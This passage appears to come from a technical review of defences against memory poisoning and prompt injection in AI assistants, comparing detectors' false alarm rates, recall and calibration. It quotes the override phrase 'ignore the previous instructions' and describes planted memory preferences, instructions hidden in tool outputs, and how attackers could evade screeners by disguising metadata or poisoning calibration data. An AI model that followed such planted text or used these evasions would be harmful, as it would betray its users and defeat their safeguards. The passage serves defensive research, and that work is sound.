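*MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026, ICML workshop) uses conformal calibration to defend against memory poisoning. It runs when the assistant retrieves memories, not when the assistant writes them. It looks for coordinated poison, where at least two of the retrieved entries come from the attacker.

The check has three stages. The first uses only metadata: how many pairs of entries were written close together in time, how much their writers overlap, and how many share a context label, such as a session. A formula combines these into a score, and MemShield flags the group if the score exceeds the 95th percentile for clean groups. In one example, a single writer wrote three of the four retrieved entries within four seconds of each other. The score is 0.91 against a threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flags the group without calling a language model.

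Groups that pass go to a language model, which classifies each entry separately. MemShield compares the highest probability of "malicious" in each group with a conformal threshold and accepts groups that pass this stage too.

The bound on the judge's FPR is α + 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of clean calibration groups. With α = 0.05 and N = 30, it is about 8.2%. The bound assumes exchangeability and again holds only on average. It doesn't cover the metadata stage, which should flag about 5% of clean groups by itself, so the two stages together could wrongly flag about 13%.

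The measured false positive rate (FPR) averaged 9.6% over 48 combinations of model, retrieval method and dataset, and exceeded 10% in 23 of them. Each combination had only 30 clean groups, so one false alarm changed its FPR by 3.3 points. In the conference abstract, Deshmukh and Das describe the results as within the 8.2% bound, which is hard to reconcile with the 9.6% in the slides.

MemShield's recall was 99%, but almost all of this came from the metadata. The judge alone caught 38% of attacks. With Mistral 7B as the judge, harmless entries scored so close to the maximum that the calibrated threshold was 1.0. The judge then flagged nothing, which satisfies any cap on false alarms but catches no attacks. When attackers disguised all three kinds of metadata at once, recall fell to 47%.

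A write-time screener couldn't use this method unchanged, because it judges each entry before the assistant retrieves it with others. The screener could compare the entry with recent writes, but in a personal assistant most entries come from the same user and many from the same session, so harmless entries would often look coordinated. A false positive rate near 10% would also be far too high for either kind of check in everyday use.

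### How much harmless data a claim needs

Conformal calibration needs a lot of data to work at a very low false-alarm cap. With n calibration entries, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a screener with 2,000 entries can't flag anything at a cap of 1 in 100,000. It would need at least 99,999 entries to flag anything at that cap.

If the true false positive rate (FPR) is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless entries is (1 − f)ⁿ, or about e^(−fn) for small f. This falls to 5% when fn is about 3, so after zero false alarms in n entries, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the FPR is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 harmless entries with no false alarms.

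Published tests are much smaller. Gowda reports an FPR of zero on 1,000 entries, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches 0.4%, the FPR in the running example. *PVDetector* (2026) sets thresholds for an FPR of at most 1% using 100 harmless queries. One false alarm in 100 queries is compatible with a true FPR of almost 5%.

Gowda's threshold, the mean plus κ standard deviations, needs only 50 calibration entries, but estimating how often rare high scores occur from so few entries requires an assumption about the distribution of scores. If harmless scores followed a normal distribution, κ = 2 would give an FPR of 2.3%, and an FPR of 1 in 100,000 would require κ of about 4.3. Real scores may have more extreme values than a normal distribution would have.

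Calibrating on fifty entries also leaves the threshold uncertain. Gowda's error bound at that size is about one standard deviation. An error that large matters because, for normally distributed scores, the FPR falls from 16% at κ = 1 to 0.1% at κ = 3. The bound is conservative, and in a test with 200 entries the actual error was about two thirds of it.

A large provider can easily collect 300,000 entries, but confirming that they are harmless is hard. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a random sample of that size would contain about three poisoned entries. If false alarms are capped at 1 in 100,000, the third-highest score sets the conformal threshold. Three unnoticed attacks could therefore raise the threshold enough to let similar attacks through. Someone would have to read at least the top-scoring entries to catch such attacks in the sample.

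### Why thresholds drift

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. The researchers set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from a curated collection, then applied them to prompts from real users. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless user prompts, depending on the language model it was monitoring. Chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%.

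Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the FPR back to around 5%, but average recall with Llama 2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. For one kind of attack on Llama 2, recall rose from 11% to 100% as the FPR increased only from 5.4% to 7.6%.

The same happens when an assistant gains users who write differently. Jacob and colleagues trained PromptShield only on English, so its error rates can't be used to predict those on Portuguese notes. Even within English, a version trained without chat data had a false positive rate of 0.32% on chat at a threshold that gave 0.05% on requests from applications.

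Bista and colleagues bound the effect of such changes. If the mix of harmless entries shifts by a distance ε, measured from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the FPR can rise as high as α + ε, where α is the cap. With a cap of 1 in 100,000, a shift of 0.001 allows an FPR about 100 times the cap.

They also advise collecting and scoring new harmless examples after any change to the model or its prompt. For memory, this should include changes to the model that extracts facts from conversations, since a new version may word the same facts differently and so change their scores, even if the screener stays the same.

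A developer can recalibrate continuously on recent entries, but must choose how far back to go. A longer window makes the threshold steadier but more outdated. In Gowda's analysis, the best window length is proportional to (σ/Δ)^(2/3), where σ is the spread of the scores and Δ is how much they drift at each step. If drift becomes eight times slower, the window should be four times as long. Recalibration also lets attackers raise the threshold if they can get enough high-scoring entries into the calibration set.

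### A quarantine band between two thresholds

A screener with one threshold has to treat a slightly suspicious entry like an obvious attack. With two, it can store entries that score below the lower threshold, reject those that score above the upper one, and quarantine the rest for a second check.

The cost rule can set both thresholds. This example keeps the earlier costs and assumes that quarantining a harmless entry costs 0.1, including occasional mistakes by the second check. It also assumes that the second check misses one poisoned entry in ten, so quarantining a poisoned entry costs 100 on average. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, quarantine then has a lower expected cost than storage when the likelihood ratio is above about 11, and rejection has a lower expected cost than quarantine when the ratio is above about 900.

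A band around the threshold works only if the attacks that the screener would otherwise miss fall inside it, and often they don't. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for three detectors at a 1% FPR on ordinary prompts and then tested them on other kinds of attack. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of the attacks and gave the missed ones an average attack probability of at most 1%, so the band wouldn't contain them.

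Lan and colleagues found the same problem in a full system. To miss at most 1% of attacks, their detectors had to pass more than 91% of all inputs to the reviewer. The reviewer, a language model with a threshold chosen to miss as few attacks as possible, had wrongly flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs during calibration. The combined systems blocked 41% to 46% of the harmless inputs. Delay aside, a second check is worth adding only if it is much better than the first at telling harmless entries from attacks.

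Some memory defences use more than a single score. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) describes a write check that can reject, quarantine, rewrite or allow an entry. One of its conditions for quarantine combines the entry's source with the claims it contains. *MemSentry* (2026) accepts a write only if its risk is low, its source is trusted and its content belongs to a harmless category. It quarantines anything from an unverified external source, whatever the risk score.

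### Separate thresholds for each source

The cost rule supports treating sources differently, but not quarantining all outside content, which would hold back 500,000 entries a day to catch 95 poisoned ones. In the running example, 5 of the 9.5 million entries from users' own words are poisoned, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 1,900 to justify blocking. For outside content, with 95 poisoned entries in 500,000, it must exceed only about 5.3. A screener with 80% recall would therefore be worth using on outside content at an FPR of up to 15%, but on users' own words only up to about 0.04%.

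Looser limits also take fewer harmless entries to test. By the 3/n rule, 20 harmless entries with no false alarms are enough to show an FPR below 15%, while showing an FPR below 0.04% takes about 7,000.

But each source needs its own calibration data. When Bista and colleagues calibrated a classifier on one collection of legitimate emails and tested it on another, the FPR was 2.1%, above the 1% cap. Harmless web pages and harmless user remarks probably differ from each other at least as much as two collections of email do.

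## False alarm rates in tests of detectors

Published tests show how much a detector's false positive rate depends on the harmless text used. One is fairly close to memory screening. Besides the experiment with planted false facts, Karunanidhi ran Aegis and several alternatives on separate collections of attacks and harmless text. Aegis is his own product, though he published the code and the summary results.

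### Ten configurations on five collections

Karunanidhi tested ten configurations: no protection, a simple list of text patterns, three ready-made detectors, two language models acting as judges, and three versions of Aegis. There were two collections of attacks. The first has 263 direct injections, which are commands addressed to the model, such as "ignore the previous instructions". The second has 250 attacks from InjecAgent, a benchmark of instructions hidden in the results of an agent's tools.

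The test used three sets of harmless text: 750 ordinary items from Dolly, a public collection of instructions; 750 entries generated from templates to resemble what an agent might save; and NotInject, 339 sentences that contain words typical of attacks.

| Configuration | Recall, direct | Recall, indirect | FPR, NotInject | FPR, Dolly | FPR, memory-like entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
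| Simple patterns | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ProtectAI classifier | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| LLM Guard | 41.4% | 65.6% | 42.8% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| Judge, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 67.2% | 4.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Aegis without a language model | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
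| Aegis with GPT-4o-mini | 67.7% | 74.4% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Aegis with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0% |

ProtectAI's classifier and LLM Guard, a toolkit for filtering prompts, have almost identical rows, probably because they run the same model. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, also tested LLM Guard, running it with ProtectAI's classifier, a fine-tuned version of a small language model called DeBERTa. The 42.8% is therefore best counted as one result, not two.

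The differences between the lowest false alarm rates rest on very few sentences. On NotInject, a rate of 42.8% is 145 of the 339 sentences, but the simple patterns flagged only 5 and the two judges flagged 12 and 14. The two-sentence gap between the judges is too small to rank them.

In the abstract, Karunanidhi reports 83.2% recall on indirect injection and a 1.5% false positive rate on NotInject, but no configuration in the table achieved both. Aegis reaches 83.2% recall only with its language-model stage, which brings its false positive rate on NotInject to 3.5%. Without that stage, its recall is 62.0%.

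Claude Haiku 4.5 also did better as a plain judge than inside Aegis. It caught more attacks of both kinds, with the same 3.5% false alarm rate on NotInject and no false alarms on the 1,500 ordinary items. Aegis's main advantage over a plain judge is therefore its lower cost, because in normal use Aegis calls the language model only on some writes.

The collection of direct injections also contains 399 harmless examples, but the results table gives no false positive rate for them. That rate would have been a useful check, since these examples come from the same source as the attacks.

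### What each stage of Aegis caught

Aegis flags an entry if any of its four stages flags it. Karunanidhi turned the stages on one after another to see what each added. The first checks length, structure and encoding, and caught no attacks. The second looks for passwords and keys, and made the 155 indirect catches mentioned earlier because those attacks contained strings that look like credentials.

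The third stage uses the rules written to detect injection. It caught 38 of the 263 direct attacks and none of the 250 indirect ones, and it caused the five false alarms on NotInject. The simple patterns had the same two rates, so the rules did no better than the simplest alternative on those collections.

The language model then added 157 direct catches, 53 indirect ones and 7 more false alarms on NotInject. It accounted for most of the instructions recognised.

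This matters for memory because a planted preference usually contains no password. A request to remember a blog as a trusted source would pass the second stage, and the rules would catch it only if its wording matched one of their patterns. A developer who ran only the low-compute stages because of the 62% figure would probably get much lower recall on such attacks.

### NotInject and over-defense

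Li and Liu released NotInject in 2024 together with a detector called InjecGuard. They attribute over-defense to words like "ignore" and "system" being so common in the attacks used for training that detectors learn to raise the score for the words alone. NotInject tests for this with harmless sentences that a language model wrote around such words. According to Shire and Kim, Li and Liu noted that the set may understate over-defense on realistic prompts from particular fields.

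Most memories about security probably don't read like NotInject sentences. For example, a note that the user works in network security contains none of the usual trigger words. Karunanidhi therefore goes too far in concluding from the 42.8% false alarm rate that a memory system would refuse about two in five harmless memories about security and be unable to remember its own configuration.

Over-defense may affect memory in a way that NotInject doesn't measure, because many legitimate memories are instructions to the assistant. Users reasonably ask an assistant to remember things like "Ignore my old address", "from now on, act as my Spanish tutor" and "always answer in French, whatever I said before", all of which resemble attacks in form.

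Shire and Kim's results suggest that a harmless prompt's form affects how likely a detector is to flag it. Their benchmark includes 872 harmless prompts on security and related subjects, taken from public collections. One of their detectors, a DeBERTa model they fine-tuned, flagged 59.1% of the prompts that assigned a role, set up a fictional scene or gave a command to run something, and 24.7% of the others. The gap persisted among prompts from a single collection, so differences between collections don't fully explain it.

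In a simpler model that adds up a weight for each word or pair of words, the strongest signs of attack included "disregard", "guidelines", "instructions" and "hidden". Words associated with overriding instructions appeared in 22.7% of the 872 harmless prompts. The model gave an attack probability of 0.85 to a user's request for help writing a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) that would resist hijacking.

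Pattern rules aren't reliably better. Karunanidhi's simple patterns flagged 1.5% of NotInject, but rules that Shire and Kim wrote flagged 22.9% of their full set of 1,472 difficult harmless prompts and caught only 3.5% of the attacks in their main test. The two studies used different rules and prompts, so the low rate on NotInject doesn't show that pattern rules generally have low false alarm rates.

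### One classifier on ten kinds of harmless text

Three of these studies tested ProtectAI's classifier, so its false alarm rates can be compared across different harmless texts. Liu and Shire and Kim both used its default threshold of 0.5, and Karunanidhi appears to have done the same.

| Harmless text | Items | Flagged | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | about 2,500 | 0.5% | Liu |
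| Business emails | about 2,500 | 1.2% | Liu |
| Ordinary instructions (Dolly) | 750 | 3.9% | Karunanidhi |
| Memory-like entries from templates | 750 | 4.0% | Karunanidhi |
| Security-related prompts from public collections | 872 | 8.3% | Shire and Kim |
| Software README files | about 2,500 | 9.8% | Liu |
| Tool outputs, AgentDojo | 339 | 30.1% | Liu |
| Prompts written to resemble attacks | 600 | 41.0% | Shire and Kim |
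| NotInject | 339 | 42.8% | Karunanidhi |
| Tool outputs, τ-bench | 1,533 | 66.9% | Liu |

The highest false alarm rate is more than 100 times the lowest. The two sets that researchers designed to provoke false alarms gave similar rates, 41.0% and 42.8%, which is some evidence that the measurements are comparable.

The highest false alarm rate came from text that nobody designed to be difficult. AgentDojo and τ-bench are benchmarks in which an agent uses tools to complete tasks such as checking a calendar or changing an airline booking, and both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model or an attacker and recorded what the tools returned, so the results were harmless by construction.

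Most of the flagged outputs look nothing like attacks. One detector, PIGuard, gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password change. The researchers behind InjecGuard built PIGuard to reduce over-defense, but it still flagged 29.5% of the AgentDojo outputs. The two detectors returned identical scores on every input Liu tried.

Formatting seems to be part of the cause. These outputs are structured records with field names, colons and brackets, and the older detectors were trained mostly on prose and prompts. Removing the field names from a related set of AgentDojo outputs cut PIGuard's FPR from 20.0% to 6.7%. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of the text. Labelling the τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its FPR from 85.6% to 4.4%.

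A memory screener could face the same problem, since a candidate entry may arrive as a bare sentence or as a record with a timestamp, a source and a user ID. A developer can test both forms before deployment and easily remove the extra fields, but removing them doesn't make the detector much better at finding attacks. At a 1% FPR, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the AgentDojo attacks after Liu removed the field names.

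The fifteen detectors' FPRs on the tool outputs ranged from zero to 93.1%. Detectors with many false alarms on AgentDojo usually had many on τ-bench too, but false alarms on ordinary prose predicted neither well. A low FPR on emails is therefore weak evidence of a low FPR on memory entries. A detector's FPR on one assistant's entries may be a good predictor of its FPR on another's if the entries have a similar format.

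A memory screener's FPR in use would be an average over all the kinds of text it sees, weighted by how common each is, and none of these rates is that average. For example, Aegis with its language-model stage flagged 1 of the 750 Dolly items (0.13%) and 3.5% of NotInject. At those rates, a heavy user who makes 7,300 writes a year would get about 10 false alarms if all the writes resembled Dolly items. If half resembled NotInject instead, as they might for someone who writes prompts for a living, there would be about 130. None of the studies measured how often real memory entries resemble any of these collections.

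### Why a high F1 score hides false alarms

Shire and Kim's fine-tuned DeBERTa had a near-perfect F1 of 0.988 on their main test, but it also flagged 31.4% of 872 security-related prompts from public collections and 48.1% of another 600 that Shire and Kim wrote to resemble attacks.

F1 does not reflect this because it includes errors only on the test examples. The test had 2,070 attacks and 1,848 harmless inputs, and the harmless inputs were mostly everyday requests that a language model had paraphrased. An F1 of 0.988 and the measured false alarm rate of 1.2% correspond to about 23 false alarms and 26 missed attacks.

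F1 could have stayed high despite many false alarms, even if the test had contained harder text. If the detector had flagged 31.4% of those 1,848 harmless inputs, it would have raised about 580 false alarms and still scored an F1 of about 0.87. A detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.69, because more than half of the inputs were attacks. Whoever assembles the test chooses that share, so F1 scores from different tests are comparable only if the shares match.

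Even at Shire and Kim's best thresholds, the detector flagged more than a fifth of the security-related prompts, because many of them scored as high as real attacks. In one training run, it gave 62.8% of the difficult harmless prompts a score of at most 0.1 and 32.1% a score of at least 0.9. Only about 5% were in between, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would reduce the FPR only from about 37% to 32%. A higher threshold would start to miss real attacks.

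The best threshold also varied between training runs. Shire and Kim trained the same model with five different random seeds and chose the threshold with the best F1 on validation data for each. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although F1 hardly changed. A developer who reused one run's threshold for another could get quite different behaviour on borderline text.

They also tried to make the scores better calibrated, so that about 80% of inputs with a score of 0.8 would be attacks. They used temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. This halved the calibration error, but the FPR on the difficult prompts stayed at 38.3%, because dividing raw scores by a positive constant can't move a probability across the 0.5 threshold.

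Rescaling the scores cannot help here if it preserves their order, because a harmless prompt that scored higher than a real attack will still score higher. The conformal calibration discussed earlier has the same limit. It can cap the FPR if the calibration set contains enough of these prompts, but only by letting through every attack that scores below them.

Retraining the detector could change which set of test prompts had the higher FPR. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless examples with security-related wording to the training data. The FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the 600 prompts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the prompts from public collections. Adding anything from 100 to 419 examples made no clear difference to the FPR on the public prompts.

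The first result shows how easily a developer can appear to have solved over-defense. The extra training examples were similar in style to the 600 test prompts, so the detector learned to accept that style. NotInject has been public since 2024, and a detector trained on similar sentences could get a very low false alarm rate on NotInject without improving on real users' notes about security. Shire and Kim didn't test whether training examples drawn from the public collections would have closed the gap.

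### Recall when false alarms are capped

A fixed FPR makes detectors easier to compare, because it shows what recall remains once the false alarms are tolerable. Akinrele and Gowda measured recall at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%. They trained several kinds of detector on 694 examples and tested each on held-out examples from the same sources and on three collections from elsewhere. These are the results for their fine-tuned DeBERTa, averaged over three training runs on different samples:

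| Test set | Harmless examples | Recall at 1% FPR | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 40 | 74% | 94% | 97% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 384 | 34% | 52% | 59% |
| Injections and NotInject | 339 | 35% | 60% | 64% |
| A general injection benchmark | 1,993 | 10% | 29% | 45% |

The result in the top row is less reliable than it looks. One per cent of 40 harmless examples is less than one example, so the threshold in effect sits just above the highest harmless score. By the ranking argument behind conformal calibration, a new harmless input from the same mix would score higher than all 40 about 1 time in 41, or 2.4% of the time.

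The results also vary a lot between training runs. On the set with NotInject, recall at a 5% FPR averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of 37 points. A developer who trains one detector the same way could get a good one or a nearly useless one.

LLM Guard caught none of the attacks on that set at a 1% FPR and 0.3% of them at a 5% FPR. This is consistent with the 42.8% FPR that Karunanidhi measured. Many NotInject sentences score as high as real attacks, so a threshold high enough to let nearly all of them through also lets the attacks through. On the general injection benchmark, LLM Guard caught 33% of attacks at a 5% FPR, more than the DeBERTa model that Akinrele and Gowda trained.

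Choosing a detector by F1 can also mean choosing the wrong one where a low FPR is required. On the general benchmark, the model with the best F1 (0.73, averaged over harmless and malicious inputs) caught 6% of attacks at a 1% FPR. Another model, with an F1 of 0.64, caught 12% at the same FPR, though both rates are poor.

Liu's comparison at a 1% FPR gives a plausible reason for such swings. PIGuard, which caught 95% of attacks on one benchmark, BIPIA, and 2% on another, had been trained on 1,116 examples constructed in the same way as BIPIA. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half, but none from the half he used for the test. The 95% therefore reflects performance on inputs of a familiar form, not simple memorisation, and is a poor forecast for other inputs.

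PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts. Liu inserted all 62 into tool outputs from τ-bench, and PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Training on an attack's wording didn't help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was new.

A detector from Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, catching 82.2% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 100% on τ-bench at a 1% false positive rate. Liu found no overlap between its training data and either benchmark, but it was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, which resemble the test data. On BIPIA's emails, tables and code, it caught only 37.7% of attacks.

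Stored memories take yet another form, usually one short extracted statement. None of the detectors in these comparisons seems to have been trained mainly on such entries, so their results, good or bad, don't transfer directly. A developer could probably gain more by training a detector on entries from the assistant's own extraction step than by choosing the detector that scores best on a public benchmark.

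All these recall figures are also optimistic. Liu set each threshold on the same harmless examples he used to measure the result, and his attacks were fixed texts not written to evade a particular detector. Neither he nor Akinrele and Gowda went below a 1% FPR, which is two and a half times the rate in the running example. Lower rates are hard to measure on small collections, because with 339 harmless sentences the smallest nonzero FPR a test can show is 0.3%.

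### Reports of zero false alarms

Zeros are common in these results, but a zero in a small test doesn't rule out many false alarms in use. Six of the nine active configurations in Karunanidhi's table flagged none of the 750 memory-like entries. By the 3/n rule, each of those zeros is compatible with a true FPR of up to 0.4%, which would mean 40,000 false alarms a day in the running example.

Even that assumes 750 independent entries, but the entries came from templates. If two entries differ only in a name or date, a screener will almost always give them the same verdict. If, say, 50 templates had produced all 750, the result would be closer to zero false alarms in 50 trials, which allows an FPR of up to 6%.

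Two detectors in Liu's study raised no false alarms on some text but did on other text. The Horizon-Labs detector flagged none of the 339 AgentDojo outputs, so by the same rule its FPR could be as high as 0.9%. It flagged 0.7% of the 1,533 τ-bench outputs, or about 11. The small version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,872 outputs from both benchmarks, which suggests an FPR below 0.16%, but it flagged 0.3% of 7,504 passages from README files, emails and web pages. Shire and Kim found that the larger version flagged 15% of their difficult harmless prompts.

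The rule applies only to text like that in the sample, so a claim of zero false positives should come with the number of harmless items, their source and how many were near-copies of each other. It should also come with a recall figure, because a system that flags nothing has no false positives either, as Karunanidhi's "no protection" row shows. None of the other three studies tested Aegis, so they provide no outside check on it. Several independent testers have evaluated ProtectAI's classifier and Prompt Guard 2.

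### A test on ordinary conversation

The largest sample of harmless writes in this work was a by-product of the planted-facts experiment. Before adding any attacks, Karunanidhi loaded the chat histories from LongMemEval into Aegis, which screened each exchange between user and assistant as a separate write. Aegis refused 109 of the 124,462 writes (0.088%) as suspected leaks of passwords or keys. The refused writes came from conversations about configuring software, where some strings looked like passwords.

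At that rate, the running example would produce about 8,800 false alarms a day. A heavy user with 7,300 writes a year would lose about six of them, or more if they often asked for help with servers.

This is a better estimate of everyday false alarms than the figures from specially written sentences, but it describes only part of Aegis. The language-model stage runs on untrusted or shared content and on entries that the rules have marked. Karunanidhi stored these conversations as private and trusted, so the language model probably checked very few of them. In the ablation, this stage raised the NotInject rate from 1.5% to 3.5%, and its FPR on ordinary conversation is unknown.

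The 109 refusals may also come from far fewer distinct conversations, because LongMemEval reuses some exchanges in the histories for different questions and Karunanidhi kept the copies separate. The refused texts were whole exchanges, whereas a system like Mem0 would screen the short facts it had extracted. A fact like "the user deploys with Docker" would be less likely to contain anything that looks like a password.

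## What screening costs an agent that is not under attack

A false positive rate doesn't measure how much worse the assistant performs without the harmless entries that a screener blocks. To find out, a researcher can run the assistant through the same harmless conversations with and without a screener, and compare its answers to questions about them. Bhowmik, who measured the 0.4% rate used in the running example, did this for four defences.

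### Four defences on harmless conversations

Bhowmik used LoCoMo, a public collection of ten long conversations, each with many sessions and a set of questions about its content. The test kept the first 150 turns of five conversations, 750 turns in all. This cut removed the evidence for most of the questions, and Bhowmik used 255 of the remaining questions. Of these, 200 were ordinary questions, and the other 55 asked about things the conversation didn't support, so the right response was to decline.

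Mem0 stored the memories and fetched ten for each question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite extracted the memories, answered the questions and ran the two defences that needed a model. A Claude model graded the ordinary answers.

The four defences were:

- the set of eight pattern rules;
- a provenance check, which blocks any turn that didn't come from the user;
- a language-model screen, which reads one turn at a time and labels it suspicious or benign;
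- a retrieval-time filter, which asks the model whether to trust or drop each fetched memory.

A fifth condition combined all four. Each condition ran three times because results varied a little even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness.

| Defence | Harmless items stopped | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.7 points | 0% |
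| Provenance check | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.8 points | 0% |
| Language-model screen | 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) | +4.7 points | 1.5% |
| Retrieval-time filter | 169 of 7,650 memories (2.2%) | +0.6 points | 3.0% |
| All four | 9 turns and 101 memories | +4.7 points | 4.5% |

The accuracy column covers the 200 ordinary questions. No defence had a detectable effect on how often the assistant declined the other 55.

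Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token. The last column compares each defence's token use with what the undefended assistant used to extract memories and answer questions. The screen adds 1.5%, probably because Mem0 already makes a much longer call on every turn. The same screen would add a higher percentage in a memory system that used fewer tokens per turn. The retrieval filter used twice as many tokens as the screen because it made 2,550 short calls per run against the screen's 750. Running both defences together used the sum of their tokens.

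The zeros in the first two rows are weak evidence. LoCoMo doesn't record where a turn came from, so the provenance check treated every turn as the user's and could not have blocked any. The pattern rules could have fired, but zero false alarms in 750 different turns is compatible with a false positive rate (FPR) of up to 0.4%.

### Three blocked turns

The screen blocked the same three turns in every run, one in each of three conversations. The repeated runs therefore add no independent evidence, and the result should be counted as 3 false alarms in 750 turns rather than 9 in 2,250. The rate is 0.4% either way, but the smaller sample gives a wider 95% confidence interval, from about 0.08% to 1.2%.

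In the running example, this range means between 8,000 and 117,000 false alarms a day instead of 40,000. A heavy user could lose between 6 and 85 memories a year. The real uncertainty is larger because the 750 turns come from only five conversations, and turns in the same conversation resemble each other.

Blocking a turn also prevents Mem0 from extracting any memories from it. The undefended assistant stored about 1.5 memories per turn, so each false alarm meant losing one or two memories on average.

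An earlier version of Bhowmik's code treated a failed call to the screener as a verdict of "benign", which can make a screener appear to raise fewer false alarms than it does. The current code stops the run if a call still fails after several retries.

### Why answer accuracy can't show so small a loss

None of the four defences detectably reduced accuracy. The confidence intervals ranged from ±2.4 to ±4.6 points, depending on the defence, and Bhowmik cautions that this result does not show that accuracy was unaffected.

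The direct effect of the write-time screen was far too small for this test to detect. If each question depended on one turn, blocking 0.4% of turns would spoil about one question in 255. That is a loss of 0.4 points, at most a sixth of the margin of error.

A larger test would need about 1,500 questions to detect a loss of 0.4%, even if the answers had no random variation and changed only because of blocked turns. An exact paired test would need six questions to go from right to wrong, and none the other way, for the result to be significant at the 5% level, and a 0.4% loss produces six such changes in about 1,500 questions.

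The experiment still suggests that screening is unlikely to do the assistant much harm. A screener might have damaged the assistant in some way other than removing a few memories, and Bhowmik's results show no sign of that. But a developer can't use them to judge whether an FPR of 0.4% is tolerable, because a screener with an FPR of 0.04% would have got the same result.

### How one blocked turn changes later memories

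The screen appears to have improved accuracy by 4.7 points, with a confidence interval from +0.4 to +9.1. Blocking three harmless turns seems unlikely to make an assistant better at answering questions, and Bhowmik doesn't count the increase as a benefit.

Blocking one turn can change the memories stored from later turns. Mem0's extraction step also reads earlier messages, so a missing turn gives the model a different prompt later on, and it may extract different facts or word them differently. In one conversation, the assistant stored 253 memories undefended and 268 with a single turn blocked. With that turn blocked, only 31% of its answers matched the undefended assistant's word for word. All of them matched under the pattern rules, which blocked nothing.

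The new set of memories may suit the test questions better or worse, mostly by luck. Accuracy also rose, from about 49% to 55%, in a conversation where the screen blocked nothing. In the same conversation, accuracy appeared to rise by 6.1 points with the pattern rules and 9.1 points with the provenance check, although neither blocked any turns in the whole experiment. The conversation had only 33 ordinary questions, so these gains amount to two and three extra correct answers.

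The interval allows for the choice of questions but mostly not for differences between memory stores. Two other tests also failed to confirm the 4.7-point gain. One looked only at questions whose result changed and gave p = 0.15. The other treated each conversation as a single observation and gave p = 0.125, but with five conversations its p-value could not have been below 0.0625.

The date can change what an assistant remembers. Mem0 includes it in its extraction prompt, and two stores of the same conversation built on different days agreed on at most 47 of 150 turns. The model's provider also seems to have changed the model during the project. When Bhowmik reran old code on one conversation, it stored 225 memories instead of 282. Anyone who compares an assistant with a screener this month to the same assistant without one last month could easily mistake such changes for the screener's effect.

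### A cost that came mostly from a different model

Bhowmik made a mistake of this kind in an earlier version of the paper, which reported that the retrieval filter cut accuracy by 4.4 points. In that version, the undefended assistant answered with Gemini, but the assistant with the filter used GPT-4o-mini both to judge memories and to answer questions, so the comparison mixed the effect of the filter with the effect of a different model.

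To separate the effect of the filter from that of the change of model, Bhowmik had GPT-4o-mini answer from the same stored memories without any filter. Accuracy was 2.9 points lower than with Gemini. Adding the filter lowered it by another 1.5 points, so the change of model caused about two thirds of the reported loss. Neither drop is detectably different from zero. With Gemini in every role, accuracy was 0.6 points higher with the filter than without it.

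No call failed in the faulty experiment, and the numbers looked plausible. Bhowmik's code now checks which model handles each call and stops the run if it is the wrong one. A developer can use a cheaper model as a screener without this problem, as long as the assistant's own model stays the same in both conditions.

### Memories withheld at retrieval

The retrieval filter had a higher false alarm rate than the write-time screen, 2.2% against 0.4%. Because the assistant fetches ten memories for each question, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. The filter's input doesn't include the question, so it tends to give the same result each time a memory is fetched. The memories it dropped were dropped 2.4 times each on average.

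An outside annotator examined 50 of these drops without knowing whether the assistant had answered correctly, and left four uncertain cases for Bhowmik to decide. The memory's content justified only 2 of the 50 drops. The other 48 were mistakes, though only 26 of the lost memories had any bearing on the question.

In only 3 of the 26 relevant cases, the assistant got a question wrong that it had got right without the filter. If that share held for all 169 drops, the filter would have turned about 10 of the 765 answers (1.3%) from right to wrong, which is also too few for the test to detect. Most questions are unaffected because the other nine memories are enough or the model would have got the answer wrong anyway.

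These figures don't show that retrieval-time filters are worse in general. Bhowmik's filter had less context than the write-time screen and a different prompt, which warned that memories might be planted. Bhowmik suggests giving the filter the question and the original turn, but didn't test this.

Wrongly blocking a memory at write time is also more serious than wrongly dropping it at retrieval. A blocked memory is unavailable for every later question, while a dropped one remains in the store, where a better filter could still let it through.

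### Refused passwords and accepted falsehoods

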